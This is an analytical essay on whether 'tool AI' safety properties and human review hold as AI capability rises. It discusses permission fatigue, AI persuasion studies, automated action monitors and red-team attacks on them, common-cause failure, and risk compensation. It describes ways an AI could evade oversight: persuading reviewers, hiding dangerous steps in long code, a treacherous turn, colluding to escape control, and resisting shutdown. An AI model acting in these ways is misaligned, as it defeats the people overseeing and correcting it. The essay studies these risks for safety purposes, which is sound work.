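More capable agents make human mediation harder partly because they do more work, which generates more permission requests. Anthropic says developers can face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day. At one minute each, 300 requests would take five hours, leaving the developer little time for the work the agent was supposed to speed up. As agents become more useful, developers are therefore more tempted to approve requests without reading them.

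A more capable system can also be harder to check. Green describes an old problem in automation, where organisations introduce a system because it does a job better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. A junior programmer can follow a ten-line change, but may not understand why an agent has reorganised 40 files to fix a fault. She can still run the program to see whether it works, but that test might not reveal a security flaw.

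### Reviewers who can be persuaded

Careful reading may not be enough if the system can persuade the reviewer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compares the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of skilled people. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran four preregistered experiments (they published their plans before collecting the data) with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations.

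In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how much more each kind of persuader shifted opinions than these neutral chats did.

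| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still beat them by about four points after coaching in which they practised against it and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

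The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

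In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with neutral chats, conversations with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and conversations with professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers' company had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions in the first three experiments had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision. This fading would do little to help a reviewer who had approved a dangerous action, because the agent would have carried it out long before the reviewer's opinion changed back.

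The participants were members of the public discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree, not reviewers of an AI system's work, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. An engineer reviewing code can run it, and an accountant can phone the supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that misaligned systems could influence the people who audit them, but they didn't test it. Their results show that AI systems have the skill to influence a reviewer, and that a reviewer who relies mainly on the system's own account has the least protection.

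The experiment in which researchers slowed the AI down suggests that, as a simple precaution, a company could limit the length of an agent's explanations and give reviewers the evidence separately. Anthropic goes further with its automated check, which receives the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent's arguments can't lead to a bad decision. Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and the outputs of its tools made the check less accurate.

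### Spending attention where it counts

The testers may have done badly because the software asked them about everything. A reviewer who sees ten important decisions a day might do much better than one who sees 300 trivial ones. The 39% rejection rate for plans gives this explanation some support, since a plan comes before the work and presents one choice that the user understands.

Some experienced users already divide their attention in this way. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that these users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks unusual. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says he uses the automated check for all his own coding, but when the agent reviews other people's code for him, he switches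 back and checks each review himself.

The automated check also shows how software could select actions for a person to read. When Anthropic tested it on real commands, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. If an agent took 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, the check would flag about eight dangerous actions and four harmless ones. A person could read all 12 carefully, but few people would read all 1,000. The 17% figure comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could be quite different.

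When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach. A person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or if the agent asks for approval. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built synthetic attacks to get past the check. The share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

Some evidence comes from actual use. Anthropic had an AI model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

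Other research supports giving people and AI separate parts of a job. In *AutoAnalysis*, studies with some division of labour had better results than studies without it, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the division was the cause. Green also sees promise in asking people to decide provisionally before they see the system's recommendation. The accountant, for example, could mark the invoices she finds suspicious before the AI shows her its list. This takes longer, but it prevents her from simply agreeing with the AI.

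Under selective review, an automated check approves most of the actions, so their safety depends on a second AI model instead of a person, and that model may share the first one's blind spots. The testers' results show that a tired person behind the check adds very little protection. Anthropic itself says the check can't replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

If reviewers read only the actions that look dangerous, they also miss the ones that look harmless, which might include a capable agent's worst actions. A company can reduce this risk by having reviewers spend part of their time on a random sample of the actions the check allowed. The sample would seldom catch a single disastrous command, but it would give reviewers some chance of noticing a long series of bad actions that the check passes as routine.

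## The objection that the properties fail when capability rises

Random checks and tired reviewers stop some bad actions by today's agents. Critics of tool AI doubt that this protection, or any of the tool properties, would hold in a much more capable system.

Critics expect a safety property to fail nearly always when the system is able to cause serious harm, because whatever makes the system dangerous may also make the property fail. Their objection concerns the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the property fails when it is needed, rather than the average failure rate.

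A cheap bicycle lock, for example, stops nearly everybody who tries to open it by hand. It doesn't stop a thief with an angle grinder, and professional bicycle thieves own angle grinders. The owner can therefore lose the bicycle even if the lock stops most attempts.

An AI system that only writes short emails can do little damage, and its user can read each one. A system that can run a company's servers for a week could do a great deal of damage. Its developers probably gave it that ability by rewarding the results of long tasks, and such training weakens myopia and outcome indifference. The system also does more work in a week than anyone will read. The same increase in capability would then make the system dangerous and remove its protections.

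### The flooded generators at Fukushima

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *Common-Cause Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, gives an international standard's definition, in which different items fail from the same direct cause within a fairly short time and no failure causes another.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still needed cooling. According to the plant's operator, TEPCO, the emergency diesel generators started and supplied the necessary power. Then a tsunami flooded many of the plant's power panels, and the generators stopped at every unit except Unit 6, cutting off the cooling that ran on their power. Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, later examined one of Unit 1's emergency power systems and concluded that the flooding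 had disabled it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in 2012 that the loss of power led to severe damage to the reactor core and a release of radioactivity. Operators also lacked reliable readings of the reactor's temperature and coolant level. The agency concluded that a plant's systems for preventing accidents should be fully independent of its systems for limiting them, because otherwise a single incident will probably disable several levels of defence.

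The generators had worked in a real power cut shortly before they failed. That was good evidence that they could handle power cuts, but no evidence that they could handle a flood.

*On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal Nuclear Safety, reports such failures in virtually all complex systems that use backups to achieve high reliability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that they can be a major cause of failure in systems with many backups. Suppose, for example, that three pumps each break down one time in ten for unrelated reasons, and a flood disables all three one time in a hundred. Unrelated breakdowns stop all three only about one time in a thousand, so the flood causes about ten out of every eleven failures of all three pumps. Adding a fourth pump that the same flood would disable wouldn't prevent the failures the flood causes.

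For tool AI, capability pressure is the equivalent of the flood. It is the strain on a safety property when a system becomes more capable or its developers train it harder to get results. The standard's definition fits best when a single training run weakens both myopia and outcome indifference. It fits human mediation less well, because reviewers may stop reading months later and for their own reasons. The critics' objection requires only the looser claim that all three properties tend to be missing in the most dangerous systems.

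### Ninety per cent fewer accidents and one per cent less harm

An invented example shows how much this objection could matter. Suppose that AI systems face 1,000 situations in which something could go wrong. In 900 of them the system is ordinary, and a failure causes 1 unit of harm. In the other 100 it is highly capable, and a failure causes 1,000 units. Without any barriers, the total harm is 900 + 100,000 = 100,900 units.

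With three barriers added, each fails independently in 10% of ordinary cases, so all three fail in about one ordinary case in 1,000. In high-capability cases, all three always fail. The barriers cut the number of harmful cases by about 90%, from 1,000 to about 101, but they cut the total loss by less than 1%, to about 100,001.

The result changes greatly if the barriers sometimes hold in the dangerous cases. If each of the three independently fails in 80% of those cases, all three fail together in 51.2% of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

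| Barriers in high-capability cases | Harmful cases | Total loss | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barriers in any case | 1,000 | 100,900 | none |
| Each always fails | 101 | 100,001 | 0.9% |
| Each fails 80% of the time, always together | 81 | 80,001 | 21% |
| Each fails 80% of the time, independently | 52 | 51,201 | 49% |

Average failure rates would mislead an engineer here. When the barriers always fail in high-capability cases, each one fails in 190 of the 1,000 cases, or 19%. An engineer who cubed 0.19 to estimate how often all three fail would expect about seven harmful cases instead of 101, and would expect them to be spread evenly between minor and severe ones. The barriers fail independently within the ordinary cases and within the high-capability cases, but not across all 1,000, because high capability makes them all fail at once.

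Tests on ordinary systems also can't show whether the barriers reduce the loss by 1% or by 49%, because the barriers perform identically in the 900 ordinary cases in all three rows that include them.

The example depends on catastrophes being far worse than other failures. If a high-capability failure caused a loss of 10 instead of 1,000, barriers that always failed in those cases would still reduce the total loss by 47%. The objection is therefore about protection against catastrophe, and someone who mainly wants to prevent everyday harm from AI can accept it and still value the properties.

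### Seven safety techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai compared seven existing safety techniques to look for common causes of failure. Three of them train a model on somebody's judgement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings, reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses another model's ratings based on written rules, and weak-to-strong generalisation has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result. The seventh technique is Scientist AI.

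For each technique, they asked whether it would be likely to fail under any of these conditions:

- **Cost:** developers can't or won't pay the safety tax.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems help one another to escape control.
- **Spillover:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
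- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| AI feedback | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
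| Weak-to-strong | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
| Iterated amplification | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

The table partly supports the critics, since four of the seven techniques fail when capability is extreme or rises suddenly. The three that train on somebody's judgement are inexpensive and easy to combine, but they have almost identical weaknesses, so a developer who used all three would gain much less protection than from three techniques with different weaknesses.

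Dung and Mai's analysis also gives defenders a reason to want something like a tool. Scientist AI still works under four conditions in which most of the less demanding techniques fail. Its only definite weakness is that they expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Private companies would then have a strong incentive to build something else, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop it. It is also unclear whether Scientist AI could be added to the other techniques as an extra layer, because it requires a different kind of training.

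The most important entry here in Dung and Mai's table is Scientist AI's entry under capability. The table marks it as unclear, but they conclude in their discussion that high capability is a failure mode. Besides worrying about manipulative chatbots, they think agency might emerge almost inevitably in a sufficiently capable system. They are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, which the table marks as safe from deception and collusion, although they say in the discussion that it may be prone to both.

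Dung and Mai's exploratory analysis considered only a sample of techniques and conditions. A more basic limit is that "fails" means any non-negligible chance of failure, whether 5% or 100%, so the table can't show whether barriers reduce the expected loss by 1% or by half.

### Blocking one route at a time

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues more specifically that a barrier that works today may fail in a more capable system. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the technical explanation website Arbital, he imagines programmers who build an AI system to make people happy. At first it organises files and tells jokes. After an upgrade, it works out that heroin would make people happier. The programmers subtract 100 points from its score whenever it gives anyone heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They ban every known drug, and it plans to invent a new one. They ban that too, and it considers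 paying people to administer heroin, then running an advertising campaign to persuade people to take it voluntarily.

After each correction, the system behaves well until its next upgrade gives it more options. Eventually it can stop the programmers from correcting it, and its options then include altering people's brains directly. Yudkowsky points out that businesses behave similarly, switching to the nearest legal alternative when a government bans a profitable practice.

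If a system seeks results and its developers allow it to act only through a person, the nearest unblocked strategy may be to get a person to act for it. It could persuade the reviewer, and AI systems are already more persuasive than skilled people in some settings. It could also hide the dangerous step in a long program that the reviewer will run without reading.

Yudkowsky lists three conditions for the argument to apply. First, the system must choose actions for their consequences, or use some other search that finds a similar option when one is blocked. Second, there must be too many options for people to list. A programmer can forbid the centre square in noughts and crosses and check that no other square is equivalent to it, but nobody can do this for every way of making people happy. Third, the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they want, unlike in chess, where they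 can define checkmate. Yudkowsky therefore prefers to limit AI systems to kinds of action that people have approved, as Google Maps is limited to roads, rather than allow everything except a list of bad actions.

A commenter on the article agreed that a system built on such patches would be hopeless, but doubted that sensible researchers would build one. He saw the problem as a reason to avoid systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky replied that the alternative they had discussed, agents that do what an overseer would approve of, would probably also maximise something once somebody specified the design in detail. Neither had an experiment to settle this. The disagreement matters for MONA, which also relies on an overseer's approval.

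### Evidence from weaker systems

Yudkowsky's other argument is about what developers can learn from a system's past behaviour. Arbital's *Context disaster* responds to the point that engineers can test an AI system in a restricted environment and release it only if it behaves well, which the philosopher John Danaher had summarised as the "safety test objection".

The article compares judging a system by its past behavior to drawing balls from a barrel. Many draws from barrel A show what the next draw from it will probably be, but they guarantee nothing about barrel B. A system that has become much more capable, or has more freedom to act, may be like barrel B.

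One reason the properties can fail as capability rises is that having more options can change which one the system prefers. Imagine a system that tries to make people smile. While it can only do assigned tasks, it produces the most smiles by doing them well. Once it can give people heroin, it can produce more smiles that way. The system still ranks options by the same rule, but its top-ranked option is no longer the best one for people.

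The system might also realise that its goals differ from its programmers' and behave as they want until they can no longer stop it. Arbital calls this a "treacherous turn". Such behaviour would make tests worse than useless, because the most dangerous systems would take the most care to pass.

A tool property can lose value as capability rises, even if the property itself doesn't weaken. A bad answer from a perfectly myopic system does little harm if the system can write only a paragraph, but it could be a disaster if the system can write a complete piece of software that thousands of companies install the same day. The more capable system would be just as myopic, but the most harmful things it could do would no longer require long-term planning.

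The article accepts that evidence from weak systems (barrel A) can reveal something about more capable ones (barrel B) when the two are similar. Its argument is mainly about outward behaviour, and it allows that some of it won't apply to internal properties from which engineers can deduce that a system will behave well later. That exception favours consequence-invariance, because engineers can check from the training procedure whether anything rewarded a predictor for its effects on the world, whereas a record of polite answers could come from an honest system or a deceptive one.

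### Children in front of a tank

The forum writer OscarD (2025) explains in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* why adding more barriers may not solve the problem. Unlike a storm or other natural hazard, an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and aim at the gap in each. A sufficiently capable one may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, no collection of ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs would keep out government hackers who know of unpatched security flaws, and one very secure layer would be better.

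Chris Leong made the same point in the comments, saying that nobody can stop a tank by lining up six children in front of it and calling that defence in depth.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on what each barrier can do alone. A child has no chance of stopping a tank, so six children have no chance either. If each barrier instead had an independent 20% chance of stopping the tank, six of them would stop it 74% of the time. OscarD accepts that uncorrelated layers could still be very useful even if each has only a small chance of blocking an attack. Leong's comparison illustrates what would follow if the tool properties were worthless against a highly capable system, but it is not evidence that they are worthless.

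Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers want more than one barrier because they assume that even a good one will sometimes fail, so they don't choose between many weak barriers and one strong one. OscarD replied that people with limited resources do have to choose. He also thinks that extra layers make a system harder to understand and may interfere with one another. He worries that AI safety researchers will build many minor defences because the main problem looks too hard.

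This is a strong argument against spending most of a safety budget on weak barriers, but it has less force against tool properties that take almost no extra effort to get. Developers who pretrain a model on fixed text, for example, get some myopia as a by-product. The drawback comes when they have to give up useful training to keep it.

### Weaker is different from useless

Defenders can answer that capability pressure comes in degrees, and the calculation shows that even a small remaining effect could matter. A single barrier that does nothing in ordinary cases and fails 99% of the time in high-capability ones would still prevent one of the 100 severe failures. That would reduce the loss by 1,000, more than the 899 prevented by the three barriers in ordinary cases. Three independent barriers that each failed 95% of the time in high-capability cases would reduce the total loss by about 15%.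 To show that the properties are nearly useless, critics therefore have to show that they almost always fail in dangerous systems, which is a much stronger claim than that they usually fail.

Shortening the optimisation horizon in the MONA gridworld helped even when the agent kept some foresight, which is a little evidence that the protection weakens gradually.

But a gridworld agent can't cause a catastrophe, and some barriers do fail suddenly. A one-metre flood wall keeps out 99 centimetres of water but very little of a two-metre wave. After Fukushima, nuclear regulators and operators looked for what the IAEA calls "cliff edge" effects, in which a small change in conditions makes an accident much worse. A treacherous turn would be a cliff edge, because the system would behave well until it was capable enough to win. The idea that pressure comes in degrees is therefore plausible for myopia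 that erodes as training horizons lengthen, but much less so for a system that already has hidden long-term aims.

### Separate causes and shared ones

The properties may also fail for different reasons, such as training on long tasks, selecting models by their results, or giving reviewers too much to read. A company could overwork its reviewers until they became inattentive while its predictor remained indifferent, or it could train an agent on long tasks while keeping a careful person in charge of every payment.

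The safety properties may fail through different mechanisms, but those mechanisms can have the same cause. A company that wants an agent to work alone for a week has a reason to reward long-term results, to choose whichever version performs best in use, and to stop requiring human permission. Similarly, a single wave at Fukushima stopped most of the generators, even though they were separate machines at several reactors.

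An intermediate case is probably more realistic than either extreme. Suppose that commercial pressure has removed all three properties in half of the high-capability cases, and that in the other half each property fails independently 60% of the time. Each property then fails 80% of the time overall, as in the table, but all three fail together in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6³ = 60.8% of cases. The total loss falls by 40%, compared with 49% if the properties fail independently in all cases and 21% if they always fail together. A shared cause of failure therefore reduces the benefit but doesn't eliminate it, as long as a sizable share of the dangerous cases don't involve that cause.

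Developers also have some control over how much the properties depend on one another. The IAEA experts recommended separating emergency power systems and adding equipment of different kinds, such as air-cooled systems. An AI company could likewise let staff who aren't responsible for the product's speed decide when people must approve an action. The pressure that removed the model's myopia would then be less likely to remove the reviewers too, although this change wouldn't make the model itself more myopic.

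### A system with no reason to look for gaps

One reply is that a myopic system, or one indifferent to outcomes, may have no motive to look for ways around its safeguards. Yudkowsky's argument about blocked strategies requires a system that seeks results, or something else that searches for ways around an obstacle, and OscarD's argument about weak layers requires an adversary that probes them. An indifferent predictor doesn't prefer a world in which its guardrail fails, so it has no reason to look for the guardrail's weaknesses. This reply is a reconstruction, but Dung and Mai similarly argue that a system without agency has no reason to deceive its developers.

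If the reply is right, a tool property could be valuable even if it blocked no harm directly. Suppose a monitor and a human reviewer are the two other barriers in 100 high-capability cases. Both always fail against a system that tries to get past them, but each independently fails half the time against one that merely makes mistakes. If a tool property removes the motive to get past them in only 20 cases, both barriers fail in the other 80 and, on average, in five of those 20. Harmful failures therefore fall from 100 to 85. Simply multiplying failure rates would miss this benefit because the property makes the other barriers more reliable.

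The reply doesn't cover cases where a person supplies the motive. OscarD expects the adversary in many dangerous situations to be either a superhuman AI system or a powerful country. A country's hackers could use an indifferent predictor to find holes in someone else's defences, and the predictor's lack of goals would not restrain them.

Training can also search for gaps even when the model does not, for example by steering an agent towards places that nobody reads. If engineers penalise one kind of bad output but still reward the result it produced, training may favour a similar output that escapes the penalty. The phrase "some other search" in Yudkowsky's conditions covers this case.

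The reply also depends on the property surviving in the system where it matters most. If high capability brings back long-term aims, the motive returns too, and the monitor and the reviewer become unreliable at the same time. Removing the motive is the largest possible benefit of a tool property, but relying on its absence also creates a serious potential common cause of failure. The reply is most persuasive for a system like Scientist AI, whose designers try to keep outcomes out of training altogether, and least persuasive for an agent that was rewarded in training for results over thousands of long tasks.

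### About eight months

A property that will eventually fail may still provide protection until then. One way to estimate how long is to track the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) both put the doubling time of this length at about four months.

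If a property holds up to some task length and then fails, the time it provides is:

**time gained = doubling time × log₂(task length at which the property fails ÷ task length now)**

Suppose systems can now do tasks that take a person two days, and the property would fail at eight days. Task length would have to double twice, so if it doubles about every four months, the property would hold for about eight months. The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that task length is a good guide to when the property fails, which nobody has shown.

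Because the growth is exponential, even a much more robust property adds little time. A property that holds for tasks up to ten times as long as today's would last about 13 months, and one that holds for tasks up to a hundred times as long would last about 27. The periods for different properties also overlap, so if myopia failed after eight months and human mediation after twelve, some protection would remain for twelve months, not twenty.

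People can use this time well only if they notice when a property starts to fail. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

Dung and Mai suggest keeping some safety methods in reserve so that developers can switch to them when conditions change. If models began to resist being shut down, for example, a developer could switch to a training method that made resistance less likely. Eight months might be enough time to adopt a method that other researchers had already tested on large models, but probably not to invent one, test it and persuade competitors to use it.

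## Whether partial barriers can make matters worse

Eight months of protection would increase the total risk if people used the time to take on more danger than the protection removed. A barrier that always fails is useless but not harmful in itself, because the accident would have happened anyway. A barrier is harmful if it raises the expected loss, which it can do only by changing how people or systems behave.

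Critics have described two ways a partial barrier could make matters worse. People may take more risk because they trust the barrier too much (false assurance). The barrier may also prevent small failures, so that the first failure comes when the system is powerful enough to do far more damage. This delay could do harm even if everyone understood the barrier perfectly.

### How much extra use cancels a barrier

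Risk compensation is the tendency of people who feel safer to act less carefully. Suppose a barrier leaves a fraction *p* of the risk on each use, and people respond by using the system *k* times as much. The total risk is then *k* × *p* times what it was, so the barrier helps only if:

**k < 1/p**

A barrier that stops half of all accidents still helps as long as use less than doubles. A barrier that stops 90% still helps until use grows tenfold, but if it stops only 10%, an 11% rise in use cancels the benefit. This is a concern for imperfect tool properties, because the weaker a barrier is, the less extra use it takes to cancel its benefit.

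Anthropic's test of permission requests provides figures for applying the rule. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands and the automated check allowed 11%, so replacing the testers with the check leaves about 13% of the risk. Use would have to grow almost eightfold to cancel that improvement, whereas the check's business users made only 25% more code changes. But code changes are a rough measure of exposure, and a developer who no longer sees each command might also give the agent riskier jobs. If each job became twice as dangerous, slightly less than fourfold growth would cancel the improvement.

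How people respond depends on what they believe about the barrier. Suppose it halves the risk of each use, and people increase their use until they think the total risk is back to its old level. If they know the true figure, they double their use, and the harm stays the same. If they think the barrier leaves only 10% of the risk, they use the system ten times as much and cause five times the original harm. The last column of the table assumes a weaker response, in which use grows only by the square root of the factor that would bring the perceived risk back to its old level.

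| Share of risk people think remains | Harm after a full response | Harm after a weaker response |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (they ignore the barrier) | 0.5 times | 0.5 times |
| 50% (the true figure) | 1 times | 0.7 times |
| 10% | 5 times | 1.6 times |

### Seat belts and reckless drivers

Economists have argued about risk compensation on the roads for half a century. In the late 1960s the US government required cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels and several other safety features. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks. He found that the rules had not reduced deaths, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises the claim as saying that extra deaths among people outside the cars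 offset the lives saved inside them.

Several later studies found a smaller response. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the benefits of the equipment appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with better data and found little or no offsetting. Cohen and Einav, whose abstract Schneier quotes in *Seat Belt Usage and Compensating Behavior*, compared seat-belt use across all US jurisdictions. They found that belts reduced total deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated, and found no significant support for the idea that belts make drivers careless.

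How strongly drivers respond to safer cars is hard to measure. In *New estimates of offsetting behavior and their implications for automobile safety regulation*, Chirinko and Harper (1993) warn that drivers are unlikely to stay passive when their cars become safer, but their estimates of the response were imprecise. Peltzman now calls his 1975 work "primitive". In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says his critics accept that some offsetting happens and dispute only how much, and that he never advised anyone not to wear a seat belt.

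The road studies therefore suggest that people often offset part of a barrier's benefit by taking more risk, but seldom all of it. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because a company that trusts its agents can run ten times as many of them, a much bigger increase than a seat belt is likely to cause in how far someone drives. Drivers also risk their own lives in a crash, whereas much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people outside the company that runs it.

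Peltzman's claim about pedestrians is useful here even if his estimate was wrong. A driver's seat belt does nothing for a pedestrian, so for the pedestrian *p* is 1, and any increase in reckless driving leaves them worse off. Similarly, if a company requires approval only for actions that could damage its own systems, the rule doesn't protect outsiders, and they would be worse off if it encouraged the company to run more agents.

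### The Nimrod safety case

False assurance can also come from documents meant to prevent it, such as safety cases. A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The plane had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written, according to a summary of *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry.

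The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave concluded that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. He wrote that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident, in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

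It is less clear that the safety case made the plane more dangerous than having none. The Air Force already believed that the Nimrod was safe and would probably have kept flying it anyway. On that evidence, the safety case was a useless barrier and a lost opportunity. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* makes the stronger charge that the safety case gave a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing safety. If so, the safety case did harm by weakening the other barriers.

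A developer whose AI system had behaved like a harmless tool for years would be just as tempted to make the assumption behind the document. After a long period of safe use, people can stop looking for the conditions in which the system would become unsafe.

### When a safer product causes more harm

Companies also respond to safety measures, and they may not pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose a company earns £1 million for each agent it runs, and the expected harm from *x* agents is £*ax*² million, so doubling the number of agents quadruples the harm. If the company pays a share *s* of the harm, its profit is highest when it runs 1/(2*sa*) agents. The table shows what happens when a safety measure halves *a*, with money in millions of pounds.

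| Share of harm the company pays | *a* | Agents | Earnings | Harm | Earnings minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| All | 0.005 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| One quarter | 0.01 | 200 | 200 | 400 | −200 |
| One quarter | 0.005 | 400 | 400 | 800 | −400 |

The safety measure doubles the harm in both cases, because the company runs twice as many agents. When the company pays for all the harm, the extra earnings outweigh the extra harm. When it pays for only a quarter, the safety measure makes society worse off. In this example, that happens whenever the company pays for less than half of the harm.

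The result changes if something other than safety limits how many agents the company runs. If it had only enough chips for 200 agents and paid for a quarter of the harm, it would run 200 agents with or without the safety measure. Halving the risk would then halve the harm, from £400 million to £200 million. Intense competition between companies therefore weakens this objection, because a company that already builds as much as it can cannot respond to extra safety by building more, though competing companies may also be less willing to pay for safety.

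Safety requirements sometimes limit what developers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused internal training and held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI adds that its requirements slow releases but give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". Barriers that justify such confidence are valuable, but a company that trusts an inadequate barrier could lift a limit that was protecting people.

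### The doomed climber

Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that safety measures can do harm even when nobody overrates them. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), they imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. A low fall might break a few bones, but a higher one might kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

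Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. **Certain failure:** a safety failure will happen. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
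4. **Common decency:** if we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't do it.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. Locking a front door, for example, doesn't help create more dangerous burglars. The philosophers present their conclusion as a puzzle and challenge readers to decide which premise is false.

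### Optimism, mitigation and holism

An optimist denies that failure is certain. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne reply that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because rarer disasters usually come later and are therefore worse. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it can. The first, which they call bottlenecking, is that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. The second, which they call the perfection barrier, is that near-perfect safety requires much finer control than causing damage does, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the wall. The third is that even if AI helped people prevent harm as much as it helped them cause it, the balance would fluctuate, and a brief lapse could be enough for a disaster.

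Someone who favours mitigation accepts that failure will come but denies that a later failure must be worse, because people can add safeguards that limit the damage. The philosophers answer that these safeguards face the same three problems, and that some harm is irreversible. Mitigation could also spread failures out, so that some come earlier and others much later. If damage rises steeply with time, the later failures would outweigh the earlier ones.

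They concede that fixing handles to the rock might make climbing safer overall, even though the climber would go higher. She would be less likely to fall and could grab a handle on the way down if she did. A tool property such as a human approval step can work like a handle, since it may prevent a harmful action and gives staff a way to halt the agent after something has gone wrong.

A holist objects to judging a safety measure only by the first failure, because people might learn from a serious accident, or the benefits of AI might outweigh its disasters. The philosophers find it hard to believe that learning could keep up with the danger, and think it reckless to gamble on the benefits.

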